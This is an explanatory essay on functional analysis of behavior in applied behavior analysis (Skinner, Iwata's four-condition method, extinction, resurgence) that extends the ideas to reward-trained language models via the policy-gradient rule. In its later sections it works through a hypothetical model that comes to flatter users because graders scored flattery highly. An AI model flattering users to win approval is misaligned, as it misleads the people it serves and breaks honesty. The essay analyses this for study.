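# Functional analysis of behavior by reinforcement history, and what it can say about the purposes of reward-trained AI

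## What is the function of a behavior in behavior analysis?

In behavior analysis, the function of a behavior is the consequence that keeps the behavior going. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner founded this branch of psychology in the 1930s. It explains what people and animals do by the circumstances they act in and by what followed when they acted the same way before. Clinicians now use its methods to treat self-injury, aggression and similar problems, often in children with developmental disabilities.

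Iwata, Pace and colleagues (1994), in *What makes extinction work*, studied children with developmental disabilities who banged their heads. One child's head banging persisted because it brought attention from adults, and another's because it interrupted educational tasks. A film of the two children's movements might not have shown any difference. Behavior analysts call the physical shape of an act its form (or topography). The two children's behavior had the same form but different functions.

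The difference matters when an adult tries to stop the head banging. If the adult ignores it by walking away each time it starts, the child who has been getting attention loses the consequence that maintained the behavior. But if the child has been getting out of lessons, walking away reinforces the head banging because it ends the lesson.

Slocum, Gottlieb and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment and Treatment of Target Behavior Maintained by Social Avoidance*, define a function as the reinforcer that maintains a person's "target behavior", meaning behavior that a therapist wants to reduce. Therapists look for the function by changing what comes before and after the behavior and recording how often the behavior then occurs. "Reinforcer" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech.

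### Reinforcers

Skinner set out most of the vocabulary in *Science and Human Behavior*, a 1953 textbook that the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014) has put online. In its demonstration, an experimenter puts a hungry pigeon in a quiet box with a food tray that the experimenter can open with a switch. The experimenter notes how high the bird usually holds its head, picks a line on the far wall that the head seldom reaches, and opens the tray briefly whenever the head goes above the line. The head almost immediately starts crossing the line more often. The experimenter can then raise the line, and after a minute or two the head seldom drops below the height it used to reach only occasionally.

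Head raising in this box is operant behavior, meaning that its future frequency depends on its past consequences. Skinner applied the term to a class of acts, which here includes any movement that gets the head over the line, since food follows every such movement. He thought it inaccurate to say that the pigeon has learned that it will get food by stretching its neck, because all anyone has observed is that food followed a movement and the movement became more frequent.

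An antecedent is whatever comes before an act, and a consequence is whatever comes after it. A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. It need not be pleasant, so a scolding can be a reinforcer if the child misbehaves more after being scolded. Skinner held that the only way to tell whether an event reinforces a given individual is to make it follow some response and see whether the response becomes more frequent. Asking the person is unreliable because people often cannot tell what has been reinforcing them.

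Defining a reinforcer as whatever strengthens behavior can seem circular, because "the behavior grew stronger because a reinforcer followed it" then looks empty. Skinner answered that sorting events by their observed effects is empirical, and that the reasoning becomes circular only if one goes on to claim that an event strengthens behavior *because* it is reinforcing. This seems right, and it limits what a functional explanation can establish. "Attention is the function of this child's head banging" means that the head banging depends on attention, but it doesn't explain why attention reinforces it. Skinner guessed that attention becomes reinforcing because people seldom give us anything unless they are attending to us, so we come to associate their attention with everything else they provide.

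Reinforcement makes a behavior more frequent, either by adding something to a situation or by taking something away. Adult attention is a positive reinforcer when the behavior produces it. Ending a lesson is negative reinforcement because the behavior removes the lesson. In everyday speech, people confuse negative reinforcement with punishment, which makes behavior less frequent.

"Escape from a lesson" can be too coarse a description of a behavior's function. A lesson includes a worksheet, but also an adult who talks, sits close and perhaps guides the child's hand. Slocum and colleagues treated five autistic teenagers whose target behavior served to end social contact itself. For each teenager, they ranked kinds of contact by how quickly the behavior began once the contact started. Making the schoolwork easier would not have addressed the contact these teenagers were escaping.

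Some behavior produces its own reinforcer without anyone else's involvement, which behavior analysts call automatic reinforcement. For example, a child may rock or hum for the sensation it produces. According to *Functional Analysis Decision-Making Considerations*, experiments often trace self-injury, repetitive movements and eating inedible things to automatic reinforcement. They trace aggression or running away to it less often. Head banging therefore has at least one possible function besides attention and escape, and if it is automatically reinforced, the adult's reaction would make little difference.

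Antecedents govern when a reinforced behavior appears. If a child's head banging has brought attention from his father but never from his teacher, he may come to do it when his father is in the room and hardly ever at school. His father's presence is then a discriminative stimulus, a cue that was present when the behavior was reinforced. The individual's condition also matters. Skinner pointed out that a pigeon that has learned to stretch its neck for food does not do so when it has just eaten. An observer may therefore not see a behavior during an afternoon even though it is fully established.

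Extinction is the decline of a behavior when its reinforcer no longer follows it. For example, if a friend never answers the phone, we call less and less and eventually stop. Clinicians also use the word for the procedure, which *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* describes as ending the link between a response and the reinforcer it used to produce. Some autism rights activists object that extinction, including planned ignoring, can traumatize a child. Which procedure counts as extinction depends on what reinforces the behavior. Ignoring head banging is extinction if attention maintains it, but if escape from a lesson maintains it, extinction means continuing the lesson.

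Extinction also differs from forgetting in that it requires the individual to keep responding without reinforcement, not just the passage of time. Skinner reported that pigeons tested as long as six years after their last reinforcement still responded for a considerable time.

### What established a behavior and what maintains it

The consequence that first made a behavior frequent may not be the one that keeps it frequent. In *Using Functional Analysis as a Framework to Guide Individualized Treatment*, Lincoln, Riehle and colleagues (2017) distinguish the circumstances in which a patient's behavior developed from the factors that trigger and maintain it now. They discuss the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as withdrawal from other people and loss of motivation. On their account, a patient might have begun to withdraw during years in an institution with little to do and few people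 to see, and might continue because each avoided encounter spares him some fear or tension. He would still get that relief after discharge, even though the original circumstances were gone.

The reinforcer that maintains a behavior usually matters most for treatment, and behavior analysts call it the behavior's "function." Skinner took the same view of behavior in general. He argued that once an organism has acquired a behavior, we may have little interest in how it did so, because the behavior's present probability depends on present contingencies (the arrangements by which consequences follow behavior).

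History matters, however, once the reinforcer stops. In Skinner's example, after one excellent meal at a new restaurant, a single bad meal may keep us from ever going back, but if the restaurant has fed us well for years, we will sit through several bad meals before we give it up. Two people who currently eat there equally often can therefore differ greatly in how long they will persist. Persistence depends on how regularly the reinforcer came as well as how often. Behavior that was reinforced only intermittently is much harder to extinguish than behavior that was reinforced every time, and on some schedules a pigeon may respond as many as 10,000 times before extinction is more or less complete. So the maintaining reinforcer accounts for how often a behavior occurs now, but predicting how long it will last unrewarded requires its reinforcement history, the record of which consequences followed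 which behaviors in which circumstances.

### Selection by consequences

Skinner came to think that reinforcement and natural selection involved the same kind of causation. Catania (2003), in *B. F. Skinner's Science and Human Behavior*, suggests that the 1953 textbook may contain Skinner's earliest comparison of the two. His fullest comparison is *Selection by Consequences* (Skinner, 1981), which covers natural selection, operant conditioning and the evolution of cultures.

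In natural selection, members of a species vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and their descendants inherit the difference. In operant conditioning, an individual's acts vary, reinforcers follow some of them, and the individual repeats those more often. Conditioning passes nothing to offspring, and Skinner granted that a reinforced behavior is "transmitted" only in the sense that it stays in the individual's repertoire. But in both processes, earlier consequences explain what exists now, without anyone having foreseen the result. Biologists must mostly reconstruct evolution because it takes so long, but researchers can watch conditioning happen, and Skinner called it "selection in progress".

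The person who delivers the reinforcers need not foresee their effect either. In an example from Skinner's textbook, a busy mother ignores her three-year-old's quiet requests but responds when he raises his voice. He starts to speak more loudly, she gets used to it, and then she responds only when he is louder still. She complains about the whining, but a psychologist trying to produce it would have done much the same. The behavior also does not have to cause the reinforcer. Skinner gave pigeons a little food every fifteen seconds whatever they were doing, and birds began to turn in circles, hop from foot to foot or strut. Each had happened to be doing something when food arrived, did it slightly more often afterwards, and so was more likely to be doing it when food came again. These birds had a real reinforcement history, though their movements had never produced any food.

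José Burgos objects that no defender of the analogy between reinforcement and natural selection has made clear what the special "causal mode" of selection by consequences is, or why ordinary mechanical causation would not do. Staddon, in *Behavior—Evolution Parallels*, accepts the analogy but notes that reinforcement can work only on the behavior that variation produces, and that some behavior cannot be selected at all. An experimenter who wants a rare act therefore has to approach it in steps. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, the experimenter feeds it first for turning toward the spot, then for moving closer, and finally for pecking. Explaining the behavior thus also requires explaining where the variation comes from. Krispin (2026), in *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, likewise lists a process that produces varying outcomes as a precondition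 for selection.

In his article, Skinner wrote that selection by consequences occurs only in living things "or in machines made by living things", and that a computer can model operant conditioning if a living thing has built and programmed it.

### How a language model gets its behavior

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. It writes by choosing one according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training a model means changing its weights, which developers usually do in stages.

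Models are first pretrained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. At each point in a passage, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the fragment that came next more probable. The model generates no text of its own during this process, so there is no behavior for a consequence to follow. A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text people write, including flattery, legal argument, code and lies. In Staddon's terms, pretraining supplies much of the variation that later selection can act on.

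Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of adjustment on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with the answers developers want. The model learns to answer questions as an assistant would. This is more like learning from a demonstration than like the pigeon's training. David Palmer's foreword to Skinner's *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969) describes a related distinction that behavior analysts make in people, between behavior shaped by consequences and behavior that follows verbal instructions. A driver with a map reaches Boston on the first attempt, without needing earlier trips to improve. So even in people, a behavior can succeed without having been reinforced before.

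In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person who rates answers, a second model trained to predict such ratings, or a suite of tests that a piece of code must pass. The score is a number called the reward. The algorithm uses it to make some outputs more probable and others less, which changes the model's policy, the probability of each action in each situation. The reward is thus a consequence of the model's behavior that changes how often the behavior recurs. How closely this resembles reinforcing a pigeon's behavior depends on the details of the update.

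A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. A user's thanks or complaint becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next answer, but it does not change the weights. Developers may use such conversations to train a later version. Skinner said that people do not carry around copies of past contingencies to consult; the contingencies are gone, but they have changed the person. That description fits a released model rather well, but the clinical idea of function fits it awkwardly. Head banging maintained by adults' attention eventually declines when the attention stops. A model's dispositions do not fade when training ends and rewards stop, so reward may have established its behavior but is not maintaining it.

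Suppose a released model flatters its users, and the developers' records show that graders gave flattering answers higher scores. A behavior analyst would know from these records what consequences flattery had in training. It is less clear that the model flatters people *in order to* win approval, since that phrase suggests a goal, an outcome that the model itself represents and adjusts its behavior to bring about. Does knowing what training rewarded tell us what a model's behavior is for, even if the model is not trying to achieve anything?

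## How is the maintaining reinforcer found?

A clinician treating a boy who hits his own head has no record of what followed each blow over the years, so behavior analysts look for the maintaining reinforcer by experiment. In a functional analysis, they arrange different consequences for the behavior and see which makes it more frequent. The developers of a language model, by contrast, can look up which of its outputs earned a high reward.

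Watching the boy in his classroom would often fail to show which reinforcer maintains his self-injury, though it would be easier and safer than an experiment. Suppose his teacher scolds him whenever he hits himself during arithmetic, and the lesson stops while she scolds him. Every blow then brings both attention and escape, so more observation can't separate them. Lerman and colleagues (1993), in *Descriptive and experimental analyses of variables maintaining self-injurious behavior*, compared observation with experiment in adults who injured themselves. Recording what came before and after the self-injury could show whether it depended on other people, but it took an experiment to tell attention from escape.

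### The four conditions

The standard procedure comes from *Toward a functional analysis of self-injury* (Iwata, Dorsey and colleagues, 1994), first published in 1982 and later reprinted in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*. The study involved nine people with developmental disabilities who injured themselves. Each participant spent sessions of about fifteen minutes in a room where an experimenter set up one of four situations.

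In the attention condition, the participant has toys, and the experimenter says she has work to do and starts reading. She ignores him until he injures himself. Then she comes over, tells him with some concern to stop, and briefly puts a hand on his shoulder. If attention maintains the self-injury, this condition should prompt it, because he gets little attention beforehand and self-injury produces it.

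In the demand condition, the experimenter gives the participant one school task after another. She tells him what to do, shows him if he doesn't do it, and guides his hands if he still doesn't. When he injures himself, she stops the task and turns away for thirty seconds.

In the alone condition, the participant is in the room by himself with nothing to play with. Observers watch from outside, and nobody reacts to anything he does. If he keeps injuring himself at a high rate over many such sessions, other people's reactions probably don't maintain the behavior, and analysts infer automatic reinforcement.

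The play condition is the control. The participant has toys, and the experimenter stays close, makes no demands, gives him friendly attention at least every thirty seconds and ignores self-injury. Because he already has attention and faces no demands, self-injury maintained by attention or by escape from demands should be rare in this condition.

What comes before the behavior matters as much in these tests as what comes after it. A child who has just had plenty of attention has little reason to hit himself for more. Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2018), in *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*, used an updated version of the procedure with four autistic children and teenagers. Before each attention session, a therapist played with the child for a minute, then began the session by turning to a magazine. They also added a tangible condition, in which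 the therapist takes away a favorite toy and returns it for twenty seconds whenever the behavior occurs. The four original conditions would miss a child who hits himself to get a toy back.

An ethical objection to the experiment is that it reinforces the behavior clinicians want to reduce. The usual reply is that the child's surroundings already reinforce the behavior every day, so a few hours of sessions add little, while a treatment aimed at the wrong reinforcer could prolong the injuries for months. I think that reply is reasonable as long as the sessions are safe. Fisher and colleagues limited each session to five minutes and padded the therapy rooms of three participants, one of whom slammed his knees and elbows against hard surfaces.

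### Reading the graph

The experimenter alternates the conditions rapidly, running several sessions a day in a changing order. This is a multielement design, which compares each participant only with himself. If a toothache makes him hit himself more one week, his rate should rise in all four conditions, and the differences between them should remain. The experimenter also repeats each condition, so a single unusual session has little effect on the result.

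The analyst then graphs the responses per minute in every session, with a separate line for each condition. She judges by eye whether one line stays above the others. The table below gives results for a hypothetical nine-year-old who slaps his face.

| Round | Attention | Demand | Alone | Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
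| 4 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean slaps per minute | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The boy slapped himself at least 1.1 times a minute in every round of the demand condition, more than in any round of the other conditions. The analyst would conclude that escape from demands maintains the slapping. She would rule out attention, since the slapping nearly stopped when it produced only attention. The low rates in the alone condition count against automatic reinforcement.

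The lines also move apart over time. In the first round, the boy slaps himself a little in every condition, perhaps because he can't yet tell them apart. By the fifth round, he does it only when it ends a task. We would expect this if his behavior is adjusting to the consequences in each condition, but it also raises the worry that the sessions themselves may be teaching him that slapping himself ends tasks.

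If a child slaps himself only while there is a task to escape, and each slap earns a thirty-second break, his rate in the demand condition could hardly exceed two slaps a minute. A scolding lasts only a few seconds, so a child whose self-injury is maintained by attention could hit himself far more often. The height of each line on the graph of response rates therefore depends partly on how long the reinforcer lasts. Fisher and colleagues dealt with this by making the attention, the break and access to the toy each last twenty seconds.

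A high rate only in the attention condition suggests that attention maintains the behavior. A high rate in the alone condition, or in all four conditions, suggests automatic reinforcement. An analyst can't tell from the demand line in the example which part of the lesson the boy is escaping, and would have to vary the parts one at a time to find out.

Iwata, Dorsey and colleagues found that rates of self-injury varied a great deal among their nine participants and from session to session. Six consistently injured themselves more in one particular condition. That condition was not the same for all six, though they shared a diagnosis of self-injury, which supports the idea that the same form of behavior can have different functions. The procedure did not identify such a condition for the other three.

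### What 152 analyses found

*The functions of self-injurious behavior* (1994) pooled 152 individual analyses from eleven years of clinical work, about 4,000 sessions in all. The average analysis took 26 sessions and six and a half hours. These are its results:

| Maintaining reinforcer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from tasks or other unpleasant events | 58 | 38.1% |
| Attention, or access to food or materials | 40 | 26.3% |
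| Automatic reinforcement | 39 | 25.7% |
| More than one of these | 8 | 5.3% |
| Could not be interpreted | 7 | 4.6% |

No single treatment would have suited most of these people. Planned ignoring, the common advice for attention-seeking behavior, would have suited at most about a quarter of them.

The article concludes that functional analysis is extremely effective at identifying what maintains self-injury in an individual. Its figures support a slightly weaker claim. The analysts saw a pattern they could interpret in 95 percent of cases, but nobody had an independent record of the true function to compare it with, so some of those interpretations could be wrong. The sample also consisted of people referred for assessment or treatment, so the shares may differ among people with milder problems.

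### Treatment as a test of the function

Treatment can partly check the result of a functional analysis. If escape maintains a child's self-injury, the self-injury should decline once it no longer brings escape, and a treatment aimed at attention should fail. Iwata, Pace and colleagues tested this with three children whose head banging had three different functions. Each child improved only when the form of extinction matched the function that the analysis had identified. This is better evidence than a clear graph, because the prediction could have failed.

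Iwata and colleagues (1990), in *Experimental analysis and extinction of self-injurious escape behavior*, had earlier done this for escape alone. All seven participants injured themselves most in the demand condition. Six then received escape extinction during lessons, meaning the lesson continued when they injured themselves. The researchers staggered the start of treatment across participants so that they could attribute an improvement to the treatment rather than to an event that affected everyone. Self-injury fell noticeably or stopped in all six. Compliance with instructions rose in every participant for whom the researchers measured it.

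The seventh participant self-injured during medical examinations. Treatment combined extinction with reinforcement for tolerating the examination, and the self-injury stopped. The improvement carried over to eight new therapists and three physicians. Because the two treatments were used together, we can't tell how much extinction contributed.

Extinction withholds the reinforcer without teaching a new way to get it. Functional communication training teaches a harmless request that produces the same reinforcer. In Wacker, Harding and colleagues' *An Evaluation of Resurgence During Functional Communication Training*, three children whose destructive behavior served to escape demands learned to finish a task and then ask for a short play break by touching a card, signing or speaking. The therapist has to know what reinforces the behavior, since teaching a child to ask for a hug doesn't help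 if he hits himself to escape lessons.

A request that works may not be enough to replace the old behavior. Hagopian, Fisher and colleagues (1998), in *Effectiveness of functional communication training with and without extinction and punishment*, summarized 21 hospital inpatients. According to MacNaul, Cividini-Motta and Randall (2024), in *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction*, 11 of the 21 first received the training without extinction, so problem behavior and the request had the same consequence. None of the 11 reached a 90 percent reduction, and problem behavior rose by an average of 17.4 percent. The clinicians then added extinction, punishment or both. This makes sense because a child who has years of practice at hitting himself to get a break has little reason to change if hitting still works as well as asking.

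A later review of 58 further cases, *Functional communication training with and without alternative reinforcement and punishment*, describes the 1998 series as showing that extinction was a necessary component. MacNaul and colleagues' results suggest that this is too strong. They treated four autistic children at home without extinction, giving better reinforcement for requests than for problem behavior. Dominick, a two-year-old, behaved badly to get a favorite item. In one version, asking got him the item for 35 seconds and problem behavior got it for 10 seconds, both after the same delay. In another, both got him the item for 10 seconds, but asking worked at once and problem behavior worked only after a 40-second wait. Both versions reduced problem behavior and increased requests in all four children.

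The treatment seems to require reinforcing the problem behavior less favorably than requests, and extinction is the extreme case, in which the problem behavior gets no reinforcement. But the sample was only four children, whose parents answered flyers and whose behavior varied in severity, while the 1998 series consisted of inpatients. If a child is breaking his own teeth, his family can't safely keep reinforcing that behavior, even less favorably than his requests.

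### Bursts and resurgence

MacNaul and colleagues list two well-known side effects of extinction, aggression and bursts. A burst is a temporary rise in the behavior when its reinforcer stops. Bursts make treatment hard to judge, since a parent who sees self-injury get worse in the first days may conclude that the clinician found the wrong function. If the parent gives in at the peak, they reinforce the child's most intense behavior, and because the reinforcement is intermittent, the behavior becomes harder to extinguish.

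Resurgence happens later, after the therapist has taught the request and the problem behavior has almost gone. The request stops working, perhaps because a parent is on the phone, and the problem behavior returns. Fisher and colleagues report that an earlier team saw this in four of five participants when requests went unanswered or were suddenly reinforced only every twelfth time.

They used a mathematical model to predict how much of the behavior comes back:

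B(t) / B(0) = 10^( −t × (c + d×r + p×R) / √(r + R) )

B(0) is the rate of the problem behavior before treatment, and B(t) is its rate after extinction has lasted for time t. The problem behavior used to earn its reinforcer at rate r, and requests earn it at rate R during treatment. The constant c is the effect of breaking the link between the behavior and its reinforcer. The constant d reflects how noticeable the change is, and p scales how strongly the reinforced request suppresses the problem behavior.

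Resurgence occurs because R appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In the numerator, R suppresses the problem behavior while requests are reinforced. In the denominator, it makes the behavior more persistent, because the child has been receiving reinforcers in that setting. When requests are no longer reinforced, the term p×R drops out of the numerator but R stays in the denominator.

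Suppose, with invented values, that problem behavior used to earn 120 reinforcers an hour and requests now earn 120 an hour, with c = 1, d = 0.001 and p = 0.05. Under the model, six sessions of treatment reduce problem behavior to about 0.2 percent of its original rate. If requests then stop earning reinforcers, problem behavior rises to about 37 percent. Six sessions of extinction alone would have left it at about 24 percent, so the training would have made this relapse worse. After thirty sessions of treatment, problem behavior would relapse to less than 1 percent of its original rate.

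The model implies that clinicians should reinforce problem behavior less often while they measure it before treatment, reinforce requests less often during treatment, and treat for longer. Fisher and colleagues combined all three changes with their four participants and found less resurgence than with the usual procedure. Because they made the changes together, the study doesn't show which one helped. They also describe the theory behind the equation, which compares behavior to a moving mass, as a guiding metaphor. Still, the study shows that a functional analysis can't fully predict relapse, because how far a child relapses also depends on how dense the earlier reinforcement was.

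### Behavior that reinforces itself

The inference to automatic reinforcement is weaker than inferences to other kinds. When attention maintains a behavior, the experimenter can give and withhold attention and see the behavior's rate change. When a sensation maintains it, she usually can't control the sensation, so she concludes by elimination that the behavior produces its own reinforcer. Iwata's lecture slides, *Problem Behavior Maintained by Automatic Reinforcement* (2016), give two requirements for this conclusion, that the behavior is insensitive to social reinforcement and that it persists when nobody is there to respond.

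But a behavior can persist in alone sessions for other reasons. A child whose parents have intermittently given him attention for hitting himself may, after years of this, keep doing it through many sessions without attention. One remedy is to keep running alone sessions, since behavior that depends on other people should eventually fade. In an example from Iwata's slides, one participant's behavior persisted through a long series of these sessions, while two others' died out.

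Some clinicians now run the alone sessions first, as a screen. Iwata reports that a brief screen of this kind agreed with the full analysis in 28 of 30 cases. This is good evidence that the screen can save time, but weaker evidence that automatic reinforcement is present, because the full analysis infers it in much the same way.

Occasionally researchers can remove the sensation itself. Iwata's slides reproduce a 1979 experiment with two children who repeatedly flipped light switches. One child flipped the switch in a median of 14 percent of the observation intervals. This fell to 4 percent when the researchers disconnected the light, rose to 17 percent when they reconnected it, and fell to 2 percent when they disconnected it again. The other child kept flipping the switch without the light, so the researchers removed the switch's sound to test whether he was doing it for that. Experiments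 like this identify automatic reinforcers as directly as the attention condition identifies attention. They are much harder to do with head banging, because researchers can't remove the sensation it produces.

Identifying automatic reinforcement also helps less with treatment. Clinicians divide automatically reinforced self-injury into subtypes, and *Application of the augmented competing stimulus assessment to identify and establish competing self-restraint items* enrolled five people, all with a subtype that researchers classify as resistant to treatment.

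### Unclear results and functions the test creates

The conditions of a functional analysis can sometimes be misleading. Hagopian, Wilson and Wilder describe a six-year-old autistic child whose problem behavior was most frequent in the play condition, which was meant to be the control. Attention seemed to set it off. The researchers ran a second analysis with two new conditions, one in which problem behavior ended attention and one in which it produced a preferred item, and the rates were higher in both. The behavior was apparently reinforced both by escape from friendly attention, which the designers of the play condition had assumed anyone would want, and by access to things the child liked.

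A functional analysis can identify only the reinforcers that the experimenter tests. When the lines for different conditions overlap, the experimenter may have left out the relevant consequence. The experimenter can keep changing the conditions, but this takes time and means more sessions in which the child may hurt himself.

A false positive is the opposite error, in which the analysis identifies a reinforcer that doesn't maintain the behavior in daily life. The test itself can cause this. Suppose a girl hits herself only to escape lessons, and nobody at home has ever given her a toy for it. In the tangible condition, the therapist hands her a tablet computer each time she hits herself. She could learn the new connection within minutes, as Skinner's pigeon did. The graph would then show a real effect of the tablet on her hitting, but one that the experiment created.

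*A Translational Evaluation of Potential Iatrogenic Effects of Single and Combined Contingencies* (Retzlaff, Fisher and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a functional analysis can itself add a new reinforcer for a behavior ("iatrogenic" means caused by the treatment or the test). This is hard to settle with real self-injury, because nobody knows what reinforces it independently of the tests. A researcher can instead teach someone a harmless act with a known reinforcer, then see whether the analysis identifies that reinforcer and whether it adds another.

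Clinicians can also protect against this by leaving out the tangible condition unless a parent reports that toys or food follow the behavior. They can check whether the behavior was already more frequent in that condition's first sessions, before the child had much chance to learn, though this is unreliable if the child learns quickly.

The experiment directly shows that a consequence *can* maintain the behavior under the conditions of the therapy room. Concluding that it *does* so at home requires further evidence about what happens there and whether a treatment based on that consequence works there. Blenkush, O'Neill and O'Neill (2023) argue in *Contingent Electric Skin Shock* that knowing which consequence maintains a behavior doesn't give anyone control over that consequence. They work at a center that treats patients with electric shocks and were defending that practice, so they have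 an interest in finding the alternatives inadequate, but they are right on this point. A therapist's praise or toys may be unable to compete with a sensation, or with relief from pain, that arrives the instant the person acts.

### Testing reinforcers singly or together

The most active dispute about the method is whether to test the reinforcers separately at all. In 2014 Gregory Hanley and colleagues introduced a procedure that starts with an open-ended interview with the child's caregivers. The experimenter then combines everything the caregivers describe into one test condition. *Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency* gives the example of a boy called Bob, whose sessions lasted three minutes each. In his test condition, the experimenter interrupted his play and asked him to play with the items in a particular way. When he misbehaved, the experimenter stopped interrupting and let him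 play as he liked. In the control condition, he could play as he liked throughout.

When Bob misbehaved, he escaped an adult's instructions and got to play the way he preferred at the same time. Defenders of the combined test say that reinforcers usually occur together like this outside the clinic. A child who gets out of a lesson generally gets something to do as well, and a break with nothing to do might not be reinforcing. Combining reinforcers can also give a clear result when separate tests do not. *Functional Analysis Decision-Making Considerations* adds that the combined test is often faster than some alternatives, although another short format, which fits brief trials into a child's ordinary routine and tests reinforcers one at a time, takes only an hour on average.

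If a child misbehaves more when misbehavior brings attention and escape together than when he gets both regardless of what he does, attention alone might maintain the behavior, or escape alone, or either one by itself, or only the two in combination. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because it never separates attention from escape.

Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2016), in *Comparisons of synthesized and individual reinforcement contingencies during functional analysis*, ran both kinds of test with five participants. Each kind gave clear results for four of them. In the four cases where the standard analysis was clear, it found that only some of the consequences in the combined test affected the behavior, which suggests that the rest were irrelevant. Hanley's side could answer that a consequence may do nothing alone and still matter in combination. To show this, a researcher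 has to test the reinforcers separately and together, and find that the combination has more effect than the separate results would predict. McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evidence for Interactive Effects During and Following Synthesized Contingency Assessments*, looked for such effects in three earlier studies and rarely found them.

Defenders of the combined analysis (usually abbreviated IISCA) also point to treatment. Fruchtman, Jessel and colleagues (2025), in *The Performance-based IISCA Can Inform Effective and Socially Meaningful Skill-based Treatment*, argue that the analysis leads to treatments that work and that families value. This may be the result that matters most to a clinician, but it is weaker evidence about function, because a treatment that gives the child every reinforcer in the package will work whichever one was responsible. The matched and mismatched extinction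 in the head-banging study was informative because it could fail in a way that pointed to a particular reinforcer.

Including irrelevant reinforcers also has drawbacks. If only attention maintains a girl's behavior, but her treatment gives her attention and a break whenever she asks, she misses lessons unnecessarily. In *Human‐operant evaluation of synthesized alternative reinforcement and resurgence*, Smith, Mauzy and colleagues note that basic research suggests the old behavior also comes back more strongly after reinforcement stops if several reinforcers followed the new response together.

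## Does reward reinforce a model as food reinforces a rat?

A hungry rat that gets a food pellet whenever it presses a bar soon presses the bar often. A grader's scores likewise make some of a language model's replies more common. Whether the scores work on the model as food works on the rat depends on what they change inside the model.

### The update rule

The simplest method of training on reward is the policy-gradient rule, and several of the algorithms that developers use on language models are refinements of it. After the model takes an action, the algorithm changes the weights by

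Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights and Δθ for the change in them. The situation s is the text so far, the action a is the reply, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave that reply in that situation. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), gives the rate at which the logarithm of that probability would rise if each weight were increased slightly. R is the reward, the baseline b is an estimate of the reward that replies in this situation usually get, and the step size α sets how far one reply can move the weights. The change in the weights is the product of the step size, the reward minus the baseline, and the gradient.

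Suppose a very small model has one weight and can answer a user's poem in only two ways, with flattery or with frank criticism. The probability of flattery is a logistic function of the weight, π = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), and θ is about −2.20, which gives a probability of 0.10. For this function, the gradient of log π is simply 1 − π, or 0.90. With a step size of 1, a single sampled reply has these effects:

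| Reply | Score minus baseline | Change in θ | New probability of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | +1 | +0.90 | 0.21 |
| Flattering | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Flattering | −1 | −0.90 | 0.04 |
| Frank | −1 | +0.10 | 0.11 |

If the next two replies are also flattering and score 1 above the baseline, the probability of flattery rises from 0.21 to 0.37 and then to 0.53. The increases shrink as the probability approaches 1, and at 0.95 another good score adds less than half a percentage point.

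A reward's effect on a model depends only on the difference between the reward and a baseline. If replies to poems usually score 5, a flattering reply that scores 6 makes flattery more common, but if they usually score 7, the same 6 makes it rarer. So a score isn't a reinforcer by itself, much as food doesn't reinforce a pigeon that has just eaten.

In the last row of the table, flattery became slightly more common although the model had not flattered anyone. The two probabilities must add up to one, so a bad score that makes frankness less likely makes flattery more likely. A developer who searches the records for high-scoring flattery and finds none therefore can't conclude that reward had nothing to do with the model's flattery.

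### Reinforcement by definition

Whether food or praise reinforces a particular individual is a question for experiment. With the policy-gradient rule, we can derive the answer. For a small step, the log-probability of the action taken changes by approximately

α × (R − b) × ‖∇ log π(a | s)‖²

The last factor is the squared length of the gradient, which can't be negative, so the sign of R − b determines whether the action becomes more or less probable. In the example, one good score should raise the log-probability of flattery by 0.81 by the formula, and the actual rise is 0.76. A reward above the baseline thus meets the behavior-analytic definition of a reinforcer almost by construction.

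The "almost" is there because real training runs differ from the derivation. Developers usually average the updates from many replies, and some of these updates cancel because they all act on the same weights. A reply that scored slightly above the baseline can become less probable if the updates from other replies outweigh its own, and a large step can also overshoot.

This definition treats reinforcement as an effect, not a mechanism. *Machine Psychology* (Johansson, 2024) gives the example of a rat that gets water for turning around when techno music plays and for pressing a lever when classical music plays. Arranging the music and water is a procedure, and the water reinforces the rat's behavior only if it makes that behavior more frequent. The definition leaves open how the rat's brain brings this about, so a machine can satisfy it. Johansson reports that psychologists have extended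 their definition of learning to machines by referring to changes of state instead of responses.

A log of high scores for flattery records only the training procedure. To show that reward reinforced the flattery, developers would also have to compare the model's behavior before and after the scoring and rule out other causes of any change.

Reinforcement learning and behaviorism have closely matching vocabularies, and Glukhov (2022) uses the match to criticize reinforcement learning. *Reward is not enough* pairs states with stimuli, actions with responses, and rewards with reinforcement and punishment. It responds to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who proposed that maximizing reward is enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence. They argued that this wasn't behaviorism, because their agents can build and use an internal state. Glukhov replied that even radical behaviorists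 never denied internal states and only gave them a minor role in explanation. He is right about Skinner, who thought that past contingencies change the organism. But the matching vocabularies don't show that the hypothesis shares behaviorism's faults, or what a model's weights do after training has changed them.

### Is reward what the model is after?

Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their designers intend), argued in 2022 that a model trained on reward won't necessarily try to get reward. Many people expect it to, and textbooks encourage this by describing the agent's job as maximizing reward. But in the policy-gradient rule, reward multiplies a change to the weights. It strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, which need not include any computation about reward.

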